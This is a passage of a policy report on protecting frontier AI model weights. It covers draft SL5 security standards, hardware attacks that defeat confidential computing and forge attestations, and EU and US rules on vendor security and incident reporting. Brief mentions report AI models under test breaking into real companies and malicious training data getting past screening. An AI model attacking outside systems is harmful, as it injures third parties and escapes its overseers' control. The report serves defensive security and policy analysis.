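A cap low enough to stop a thief could also make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. If each update is as large as the 2-terabyte model and the sites exchange one per day, the link has to carry 185 megabits per second, or 185 times the capacity of the exit in the example above. The authors mention carrying updates between sites once a day on physical media but call the idea speculative.

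Screening outside data is another weak point. The authors concede that the best available methods do not work against sophisticated attackers, so malicious data may get through the waiting area where new data is screened.

Finally, the draft lets a company's own security chief certify its protected rooms, but raises the question of whether this means much compared with government certification. Self-certification by a vendor would mean little, because the developer would be relying on the word of the company it wanted to check.

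### How far to trust the experts

These levels are informed judgements. Neither document reports a trial in which skilled attackers tried to steal weights from a system built to its rules, or compares breaches at companies with and without those rules.

RAND's researchers looked for a real case of each type of attack, and they disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. But the feasibility scores are not true averages, because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers.

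RAND reported that the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer can therefore write the lower levels into vendor contracts with some confidence. The measures listed for the higher levels are a reasonable plan, but it is much less certain that they would stop a particular state.

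The people consulted also had interests at stake. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 worked at frontier AI companies. Contributors to the draft SL5 standard include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the chief technology officer of Irregular, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. Developers' staff know better than anyone what is workable, but their employers would have to pay for the measures. Irregular sells security testing and could gain from strict rules. The draft is not lenient, but it does not cover serving models to the public, from which developers earn much of their money. It leaves this out because it focuses on automated research, but the omission also spares developers the most expensive conflict between security and sales.

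The documents' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people helped with several of them. Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, advised RAND, contributed to the draft standard and co-wrote the 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities*. A co-founder of Irregular co-wrote both the RAND report and the agenda.

### The cost of starting early

The most serious practical objection is that companies won't accept these rules. Isolated networks and signed code slow research, and a developer that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors. The SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. A company under pressure might adopt weaker measures and still call them SL5.

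Thiergart and colleagues reply that developers don't have to put every measure into effect now. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This requires early work because a chip's security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts, and a finished data centre is hard to rebuild as a secure facility. Without that work, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo similarly argues for a national programme that would give the US government and industry the option of reaching SL5.

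The argument is convincing for buildings and chips, which nobody can produce in six months. It is weaker for rules about staff and code, which a company can introduce faster and which would slow its work from the first day. Preparing is also expensive, since the measures with the longest lead times include new facilities and specialised hardware. But a developer about to sign a long data centre lease can at least reserve a separate room and separate machines for the weights, and ask the cloud provider to plan for vetted staff. Adding these later would probably cost more.

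Trials in mock data centres may provide better evidence. The SL5 team is prototyping such centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The trials could show how much the rules slow researchers down, and outside attackers could try to breach the enclave.

The draft is also voluntary. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries and found that successful regimes need capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The draft provides mainly the requirements.

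Gekker and colleagues collected priorities from more than 20 experts. A national strategy for deterring the theft and sabotage of AI systems ranked first by importance, and sharing information about incidents ranked second. Incident sharing also ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, so it is a good candidate for early action. A vendor contract could support it by letting the developer share what it learns with the vendor's other customers.

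Specifications for high-quality security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. This result deserves some caution because Irregular's staff helped design the interviews, although RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth, but neither of these hardware protections was among the six most cost-effective areas. In 2024, RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step for protecting weights, but they warned that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

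## Laboratory attacks: whether hardware can keep weights from the cloud operator

To run a model, a cloud provider has to decrypt the weights on machines that the provider owns. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can copy the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to hide them even from the machine's owner.

Hardware protection works fairly well against an intruder who has broken into the provider's network, as long as the chips have the latest fixes, but much less well against the provider itself or anyone else who can open its servers. The physical attacks that RAND's experts warned about in 2024 have since become cheap, and one published in September 2026 needs $159 of parts.

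### How a developer releases weights to a machine it does not own

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among them, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read them all. Intel and AMD sell processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment.

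The developer still needs to know that its weights are going into such an area and not onto an ordinary server. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a typical exchange:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the provider. The decryption key stays on a key server that the developer controls.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. As it loads, the processor computes a measurement, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
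3. The virtual machine asks the key server for a random number that works only once. The processor then signs an attestation containing this number, the measurement and a fresh encryption key for the reply.
4. The key server checks that the signature leads back to the chip's maker, that nobody has revoked it and that the random number is the right one. It then looks for the measurement on the developer's list of approved software.
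5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected area.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPU has to provide an attestation too. Nvidia's system also encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPUs.

### What a valid attestation proves

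A valid attestation proves that a key certified by the chipmaker signed a particular measurement in response to a particular request. To conclude that the approved software is running in protected memory, the developer must also assume that the key has never left its chip and that the chip reported the measurement correctly. Researchers broke both assumptions in 2025 and 2026.

Even when both assumptions hold, the approved software may have a flaw that lets a user read the weights. The attestation would still be valid, because it confirms which program started, not whether that program is safe. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that the usual threat model excludes attacks through the protected program and attacks on the hardware.

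Side channels are another gap. A hypervisor that can't read a virtual machine's memory may still observe which parts of it the machine uses, and when. Researchers traced such patterns on Intel chips with a tool called TDXRay. AMD reviewed their paper and, in its own document titled *TDXRay*, described the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. AMD recommends writing software whose timing does not depend on secrets.

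Attestation also does not prevent misuse of a legitimate endpoint. The group that reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview sent requests to a running model, and a server with perfect attestation would have answered them.

### Attacks with a circuit board in the memory slot

Intel's protection for personal computers could detect tampering with encrypted memory, but it covered only 512 megabytes. To protect the terabyte or less that servers needed, chipmakers gave up some of the older guarantees. The same data at the same memory address now always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeats. The processor also can't tell whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

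Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker generally also needs control of the server's software, which a cloud operator already has.

Battering RAM, which KU Leuven announced in September 2025, redirects the processor's memory requests so that the attacker can read protected data. WireTap, which only observes memory traffic, extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

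In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, while the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that had Intel's full approval. With that key they could sign any attestation they liked for software running without protection.

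The same team also got past Nvidia's check. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran GPU work without any protection. The attack relied on a weakness in the processor next to the GPU, so they did not have to break the GPU itself.

The newest of these attacks, DDRop, uses a board that makes the memory discard selected updates, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used it against TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines. They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data so that the victim noticed nothing. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so five independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

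They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of an approved one. This is probably the greater danger for model weights, because a key server would detect a genuine chip that appeared to be running approved software and would send the decryption key to the attacker's program.

| Attack | Protection broken | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
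| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but a stricter memory mode helps |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine | Both: out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and forged attestations | Coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

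SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of the WireTap equipment. The DDRop figure excludes research and assembly, but the team has published its designs, so others can skip most of the research.

Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by pointing out that it had never promised its memory encryption would stop attackers with physical access. It declined to list the attacks in the public catalogue of flaws. Intel took the same position on DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

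The stricter mode that Intel recommended as a defense against Battering RAM only partly protects against DDRop. It would prevent the debug-mode attack on another customer, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no software update can change how current processors encrypt memory. A developer should therefore expect servers already in use to remain vulnerable to this kind of attack until they are replaced.

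### Attacks that need only software

A thief who has taken over a cloud provider's administration systems from abroad can't insert a circuit board, but several attacks published in 2026 broke AMD's protection without one.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack called Fabricked in April. Tom's Hardware reported that it lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestations, and that it worked every time. The attack exploits how the server starts up. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that AMD lets the motherboard maker's startup software set most of the routes that data takes inside the processor, and relies on a security chip to check them. Intel supplies signed software for this job.

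In September the group published a second attack on the same routes. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a host can redirect the security chip's own reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. The chip's checks pass, but memory protection is never set up. The result is much the same as Fabricked's.

*SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small store for recently used data. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports an attack that interferes with a protected machine without reading its memory and affects AMD chips from Zen 1 through Zen 5.

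AMD treats these attacks differently from the physical ones and has fixed several of them. It rated StackWarp low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025. It listed its own fixes for Mior and Skyfall on 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that server makers were due to receive the wider firmware updates only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. The server makers then have to pass the updates on to the cloud providers, which have to install them.

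A key server can speed up firmware updates by refusing any processor whose firmware is out of date. The provider then has a strong reason to install updates, because its machines can't load the model without them. But a developer that stops accepting old firmware on the day a patch appears could take its own service offline, so it needs to set a deadline that the provider can meet.

Checking the version a chip reports is not always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that secret can make an old, vulnerable chip look like an updated one. A developer would do better to leave Milan processors off its list of approved hardware.

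Most of these attacks target AMD's chips, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Researchers who have learned one company's design tend to keep finding flaws in it, as the Zurich group did, and DDRop was most damaging against Intel's TDX.

### Trusted with the hardware, distrusted with the software

Cloud companies advertise confidential computing as protection from the cloud company itself. However, the hardware makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks, and the cloud company has physical access to the machines. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers, is unusually explicit that the provider is trusted with the hardware but not with operating the hypervisor. Chuang and colleagues conclude, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

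The makers have a reasonable defence for accepting weaker resistance to physical attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards protection that is less resistant to such attacks but slows computation very little. The older protection covered 512 megabytes, which would be useless for a frontier model. Data centres also have guards, locks and cameras, so it is not obvious that chips should have to provide physical security too.

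The arrangement also makes some sense because far more people can usually log in to a server than can touch it. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 of a provider's staff could reach the weights through administration software, 100 could open the servers, and each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one person helps in a given year is about 86 per cent for the group of 2,000 and about 10 per cent for the group of 100. Confidential computing that worked perfectly against software attacks would therefore reduce the developer's annual risk from about 86 per cent to about 10 per cent.

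But it would not eliminate the risk, and it would not help if the company itself, or its government, wanted the weights. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, boards planted in servers during delivery, and access that authorities compel. Their board takes minutes to install, and after that one visit the attack runs entirely in software.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a company with no motive to cheat run the hardware, and considers cloud providers natural candidates because outsiders can hardly get near their machines. This works well when the provider stands between two other parties, but is less convincing for model weights, which the provider itself may have a motive to steal. A provider caught stealing a customer's model would lose a great deal of business, but Google, for example, rents machines to customers whose models compete with its own frontier models.

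So today's chips alone can't protect a developer's weights from the cloud operator. The developer also needs control over who opens the servers, through measures like the escorts and two-person rules in the draft SL5 standard.

### Accepting only named machines

An extracted attestation key threatens every developer whose key server accepts any genuine chip. A thief could buy a second-hand server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the decryption key for the weights. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, but an intruder in the provider's network might have both.

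A developer can address this by accepting only particular processors whose locations it knows, so that a thief would have to reach one of those machines. Intel points out that platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which an organisation vouches for the machines it manages. After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to restrict attestation to known chips or data centres.

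The provider can't move a model to spare machines until the developer has added them to the list, but this loss of flexibility seems minor when the weights are worth billions of dollars.

The list helps only if the key reaches the machine that passed the check. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection so that a client verified a legitimate server but sent its data to a malicious one. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Putting the reply key inside the attestation, as described above, should make such a diversion harder, but a developer should still have someone attack its key server before relying on it.

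None of this stops the operator, whose machines are on the list.

### What Nvidia's chips lack

The draft SL5 standard calls for a GPU that protects itself even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the GPU would decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because they depend on a protected main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes the same dependence in the earlier H100. An attacker who breaks the protections of an Intel or AMD processor can therefore also compromise the Nvidia GPU that depends on it.

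Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the weights in the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that it does. *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights are left unencrypted there because encryption would slow down every step of the model's work, and that access rules control which programs may read them. *CloakLM* is probably right. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security, and they found almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations, as one would expect if its memory is not encrypted.

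Weights are readable in GPU memory, but data-centre GPUs have this memory in the same package as the chip, which leaves no slot for an interposer. Attackers are more likely to get in through software. *GPUBreach* (2026) showed that hostile code running on the same GPU could leak a language model's weights from its memory. The main demonstrations used a desktop or workstation GPU, so the result may not carry over to data-centre chips, but it is a good reason not to share a GPU with strangers.

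Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, removes the dependence on the main processor. The chip controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks the chip runs, which guards against harmful combinations of approved programs.

A GPU built this way would make interposer attacks on the main processor's memory much less useful, since the weights would never be readable there. It might not protect the weights from an attack on the GPU itself, for which Thiergart and colleagues want separate tamper protection. Ascend-CC is also only a research design, and developers can't buy it from Nvidia.

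### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for key release. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, for example in a cloud that has to stay inside one country. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them. The developer can later stop a machine from getting the key again, but this does not recall weights that someone has already copied.

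OPAQUE says it has run the full exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to Pogorelec, however, the public demonstration runs the key server and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's attestation and a placeholder instead of a real key.

The standard also comes with 91 tests, which use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A company that passes all 91 has shown that its software follows the rules of the exchange, but not that any chip protected any weights. A vendor might advertise the result as more than that, so a developer should ask for a test on the machines that will hold the model.

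The standard also shares the main weakness of attestation, which is that a signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from a thief who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. The weakness matters more here than in a large cloud, because the customer has the server on its own premises and may have unlimited time alone with it.

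Even so, a common format would be useful. Without one, each developer has to write its own rules for each cloud, and outsiders have nothing standard to check.

### What is in use, and what it costs in speed

Microsoft and Google both rent out protected virtual machines, but it is much less clear from public information how much developers use them for frontier weights. Meta uses protected machines for Private Processing, an AI service in WhatsApp, but does so to protect users' messages. AWS itself makes the Nitro hardware meant to keep it out of its AI Factories, so a developer would want someone independent to examine that hardware.

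Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse hardware protection, at least for inference. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with protection on and off on the same server, using eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips.

| Work | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
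| Inference with standard software or unfavourable settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Both work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low slowdown figures, but they explain the result well enough for others to check it. Every command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test, one step of a model's work took 181 separate commands, and protection made that step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the commands into one, protection lengthened the step by only 4 per cent. If a provider reports a 35 per cent loss, the cause may be untuned software.

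Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange data, and protection encrypts all of it. A 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed would add 10 to 15 days to a 100-day training run. A developer in a close race might well refuse to accept that delay.

The measurements cover only a single server, and the largest models may not fit on one. Eight B200 chips have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, less than the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example of a narrow exit. A model that size would have to run across several servers unless its owner compressed it. Asad and Grunseid expect protected traffic between servers to be harder to speed up, but they did not measure it.

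## Laws, codes and contracts: what is already required, and of whom

Current chips can't reliably prevent the company that runs them from accessing model weights, so a developer has to rely on the security duties of its cloud provider and other vendors. AI laws impose almost none of those duties. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all regulate the developer and leave it to bind its vendors by contract.

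Their reporting rules also differ. If thieves copied a model's weights without injuring anyone, a developer that had signed the EU's code of practice would have five days to report the theft, but the three state laws would not require a report.

| Rules | Who has duties | What they protect | Effect on vendors | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market | The model and its physical infrastructure | Indirect, through the developer | EU AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
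| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Unreleased weights | No direct duties | No routine inspector | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | No direct duties | State financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Auditors assess who is responsible for contractors' compliance | Private auditors, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
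| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, though developers can volunteer | Models with advanced hacking ability | Government helps choose early-access partners | Government, if the developer agrees | None |

### What the EU code means for a developer's vendors

*Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* of the European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The duty falls on the "provider", which is usually the developer. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, but as developers of their own models, so their signatures don't cover other companies' models in their data centres.

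The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the code's security measures. A signatory keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and restricts who can enter the data centres. It uses confidential computing "as appropriate". It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights.

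These measures apply wherever the weights are, so a signatory that keeps weights on a vendor's machines needs the vendor's help to comply with the code. Anthropic, for example, can't list the machines inside AWS accounts it can't enter, so it needs AWS to supply the list. If a vendor refuses a measure, the signatory may substitute another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

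The code requires signatories to plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced people with several months and €1 million. This is a fairly low minimum, since the draft SL5 standard assumes a budget roughly a thousand times larger. Signatories must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect, so a developer that expects an attack by a state would have to plan for more than the minimum.

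Some measures are also too slow for the attacks of 2026. Signatories check who is authorized to access the weights at least every six months. LiteLLM's uncancelled key stayed valid for 136 days before an intruder used it, so reviews six months apart could easily have missed it.

The code requires evaluators to have appropriate security protocols. To protect the integrity of a test, it also bars the developer from storing or analysing the test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. This trade-off between test integrity and security matters after the incidents at Irregular, because those records are where a developer might notice a model attacking a real company. The developer therefore needs to get permission for security monitoring before the test begins.

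The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask the developer to withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

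These powers target developers, so the Office would usually learn about a vendor's security from the developer's documents. It may also hear from the vendor's staff, because its whistleblower tool is open to people who work with developers. Few officials are available to follow up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit responsible for these models as small and cites a recommendation to expand the Office's supervisory capacity to at least 160 staff by 2030.

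### Three state laws built on one template

California, New York and Illinois use the same core template for their frontier AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

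SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, and it has no equivalent requirement for endpoint credentials, training methods or the data that contractors hold.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased". If the word means weights that the public can't download, the framework has to cover Claude on Bedrock. If it means models that are not yet on sale, the requirement lapses at launch, just when cloud providers receive their copies. The EU code avoids this problem because its security duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

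Under California law, sending a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish the report that a release would require. This makes outside testing easier, but it also means the public may not learn who received the model.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This could affect vendors, because the department already requires banks and insurers to have security policies for their outside service providers. Whether it can require the same of AI developers under the RAISE Act is untested. Penalties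 can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that enforcement will not begin until January 2027.

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff are responsible for its contractors' compliance. An auditor could therefore criticize a developer that put nobody in charge of its vendors. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to enter a vendor's premises.

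The governor signed the Act in July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* dates the weight-security duty to 2027, although the statute gives 1 January 2028. Throughout 2027, the Act will therefore require developers to report incidents but not to publish a security framework.

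The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Act, set the penalties shown in the table and left enforcement to the state's attorney general. It also required large developers to file a yearly statement naming their main owners. Requiring that statement to also name the companies that hold a developer's weights would be a small change, and it would give the state its first list of those companies.

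### Would anyone have to report a theft?

In all three states, unauthorized access to weights is a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's original law was stricter. It would have required a report within 72 hours of such access, which it listed as an example of an event suggesting that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law added the injury condition, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

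Requiring a theft to be reported only after it causes an injury nearly defeats the purpose of reporting it. A government can help most before anyone has misused the stolen copy, when it can warn other developers and look for the thief. Under this condition, someone must first connect an injury to a copy running on unknown machines, perhaps in another country.

California also requires reports of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in lost property. The harm must come from something the model itself does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A person copying the weights doesn't meet that test, even though property includes intangible property and a frontier model may well be worth that much. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life adds little, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety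 incidents.

The EU code covers theft of model weights even when it causes no injury. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "exfiltration" of weights, which the code defines to include access by an unauthorized person. The main text refers to breaches that the model's involvement has led to, so a developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a theft in which the model did nothing, but this reading would make the definition pointless. The Commission published a form for such reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

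| Event | EU code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Outsiders use a restricted model through an endpoint | Unclear | No report |
| A model under test breaks into real companies | Probably a report within 5 days | No report unless it causes injury or a catastrophe |
| Stolen weights lead to an injury | Report within 5 days of learning of the theft | Report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
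| A contractor leaks training methods | Probably no report | No report |

The second row is the Mythos case as Bloomberg described it. The outsiders sent requests to a running model, which differs from taking weights from storage. A European regulator might still call this a serious breach, since the code's list of examples is open-ended and Mythos was restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the outsiders caused no serious incident because they asked for simple websites. Even if the access was not reportable, it would raise questions about the separate duty to prevent unauthorized access.

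A developer can report incidents voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they published accounts of attacks their models carried out during tests. But companies have less reason to volunteer a report when the incident is more embarrassing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

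### The vendor may know first

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't start if a vendor discovers a theft and doesn't tell the developer.

Vendors were often slow to report incidents in 2026. Fireworks may have taken 27 days to tell Notion about the credential misuse it had discovered. If a host took that long to tell a developer about stolen weights, the AI Office could receive the developer's report 32 days after the host discovered the theft without anyone missing the code's deadline. Irregular took about two months to tell its clients what their models had done. The code asks developers to tell outside companies how to report incidents, but it does not require those companies to report them.

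Data protection law handles the same problem better. In California, a business that holds personal information on behalf of its owner must tell the owner about a breach immediately after discovering it. EU law requires a company that processes personal data for another company to notify that company of a breach without undue delay. If a breach exposes both personal data and a frontier model, the vendor therefore has a legal duty to tell its client about the data, but perhaps only a contractual duty to tell it about the model.

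General cybersecurity law fills part of the gap in Europe. Under the NIS2 directive, cloud and data-centre companies must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The theft of a customer's weights would probably qualify. But the directive is less strict about informing customers. Many data contractors and small testers probably fall outside it.

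### Washington's voluntary framework

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created no security duties for developers or vendors. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to measure models' hacking ability in a classified process and to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

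The order attaches conditions on cybersecurity, insider risk and confidentiality to the government's access, but lists none for the trusted partners, whom the government may help choose. This is a missed opportunity, because Mythos went to partners of this kind and the reported intrusion came through a vendor. Agencies could still require good security of the partners they help select. The order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licences, but that does not prevent agencies from setting a condition for joining a voluntary programme.

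Congress has been more willing to set rules where the Pentagon is the customer. The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act, which became law in December 2025, has a separate subtitle on AI (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Section 1513 of the act requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The framework is meant to bind contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). It would protect weights, source code and training data (OSIbeyond, *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*).

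Section 1513 is the closest US law comes to a direct duty on hosts. AWS would have to follow the framework when it ran a model for the Pentagon, but not when it ran the same model for a bank. A host might still use one set of controls for both.

The framework may also take years to bind contractors. Section 1513 applies to the Pentagon, and contractors have no obligations under it until the department adds the requirements to its purchasing rules. For some provisions of the act, this can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, so counting from December 2025, the rules might not take effect until the end of 2027, or even 2029. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also requires the Pentagon to weigh the costs of the security requirements against their benefits, which gives contractors a basis for asking for weaker requirements.

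A related provision, Section 1512 of the US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA*, called for a report on the Pentagon's AI security by 31 August 2026. The report is meant to cover gaps and any further powers the department needs, so it could lead to changes before the purchasing rules are ready.

### What developers and clouds promise

Most of a vendor's specific duties come from its contract with the developer. These contracts are largely private, but developers' published safety frameworks give some idea of what they should contain. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets security goals by reference to RAND's levels. If Google applies those levels in full, RAND's rules for suppliers also apply.

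Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily and can revise them, but under SB 53 a large developer in California must now comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. If the framework promises that every host will meet a certain standard, and the developer uses a host that doesn't, the state can seek a penalty from the developer.

The law thus gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that writes "we review our vendors" is much safer from prosecution than one that names a standard and a deadline. SB 53 does make it harder to weaken a promise unnoticed, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

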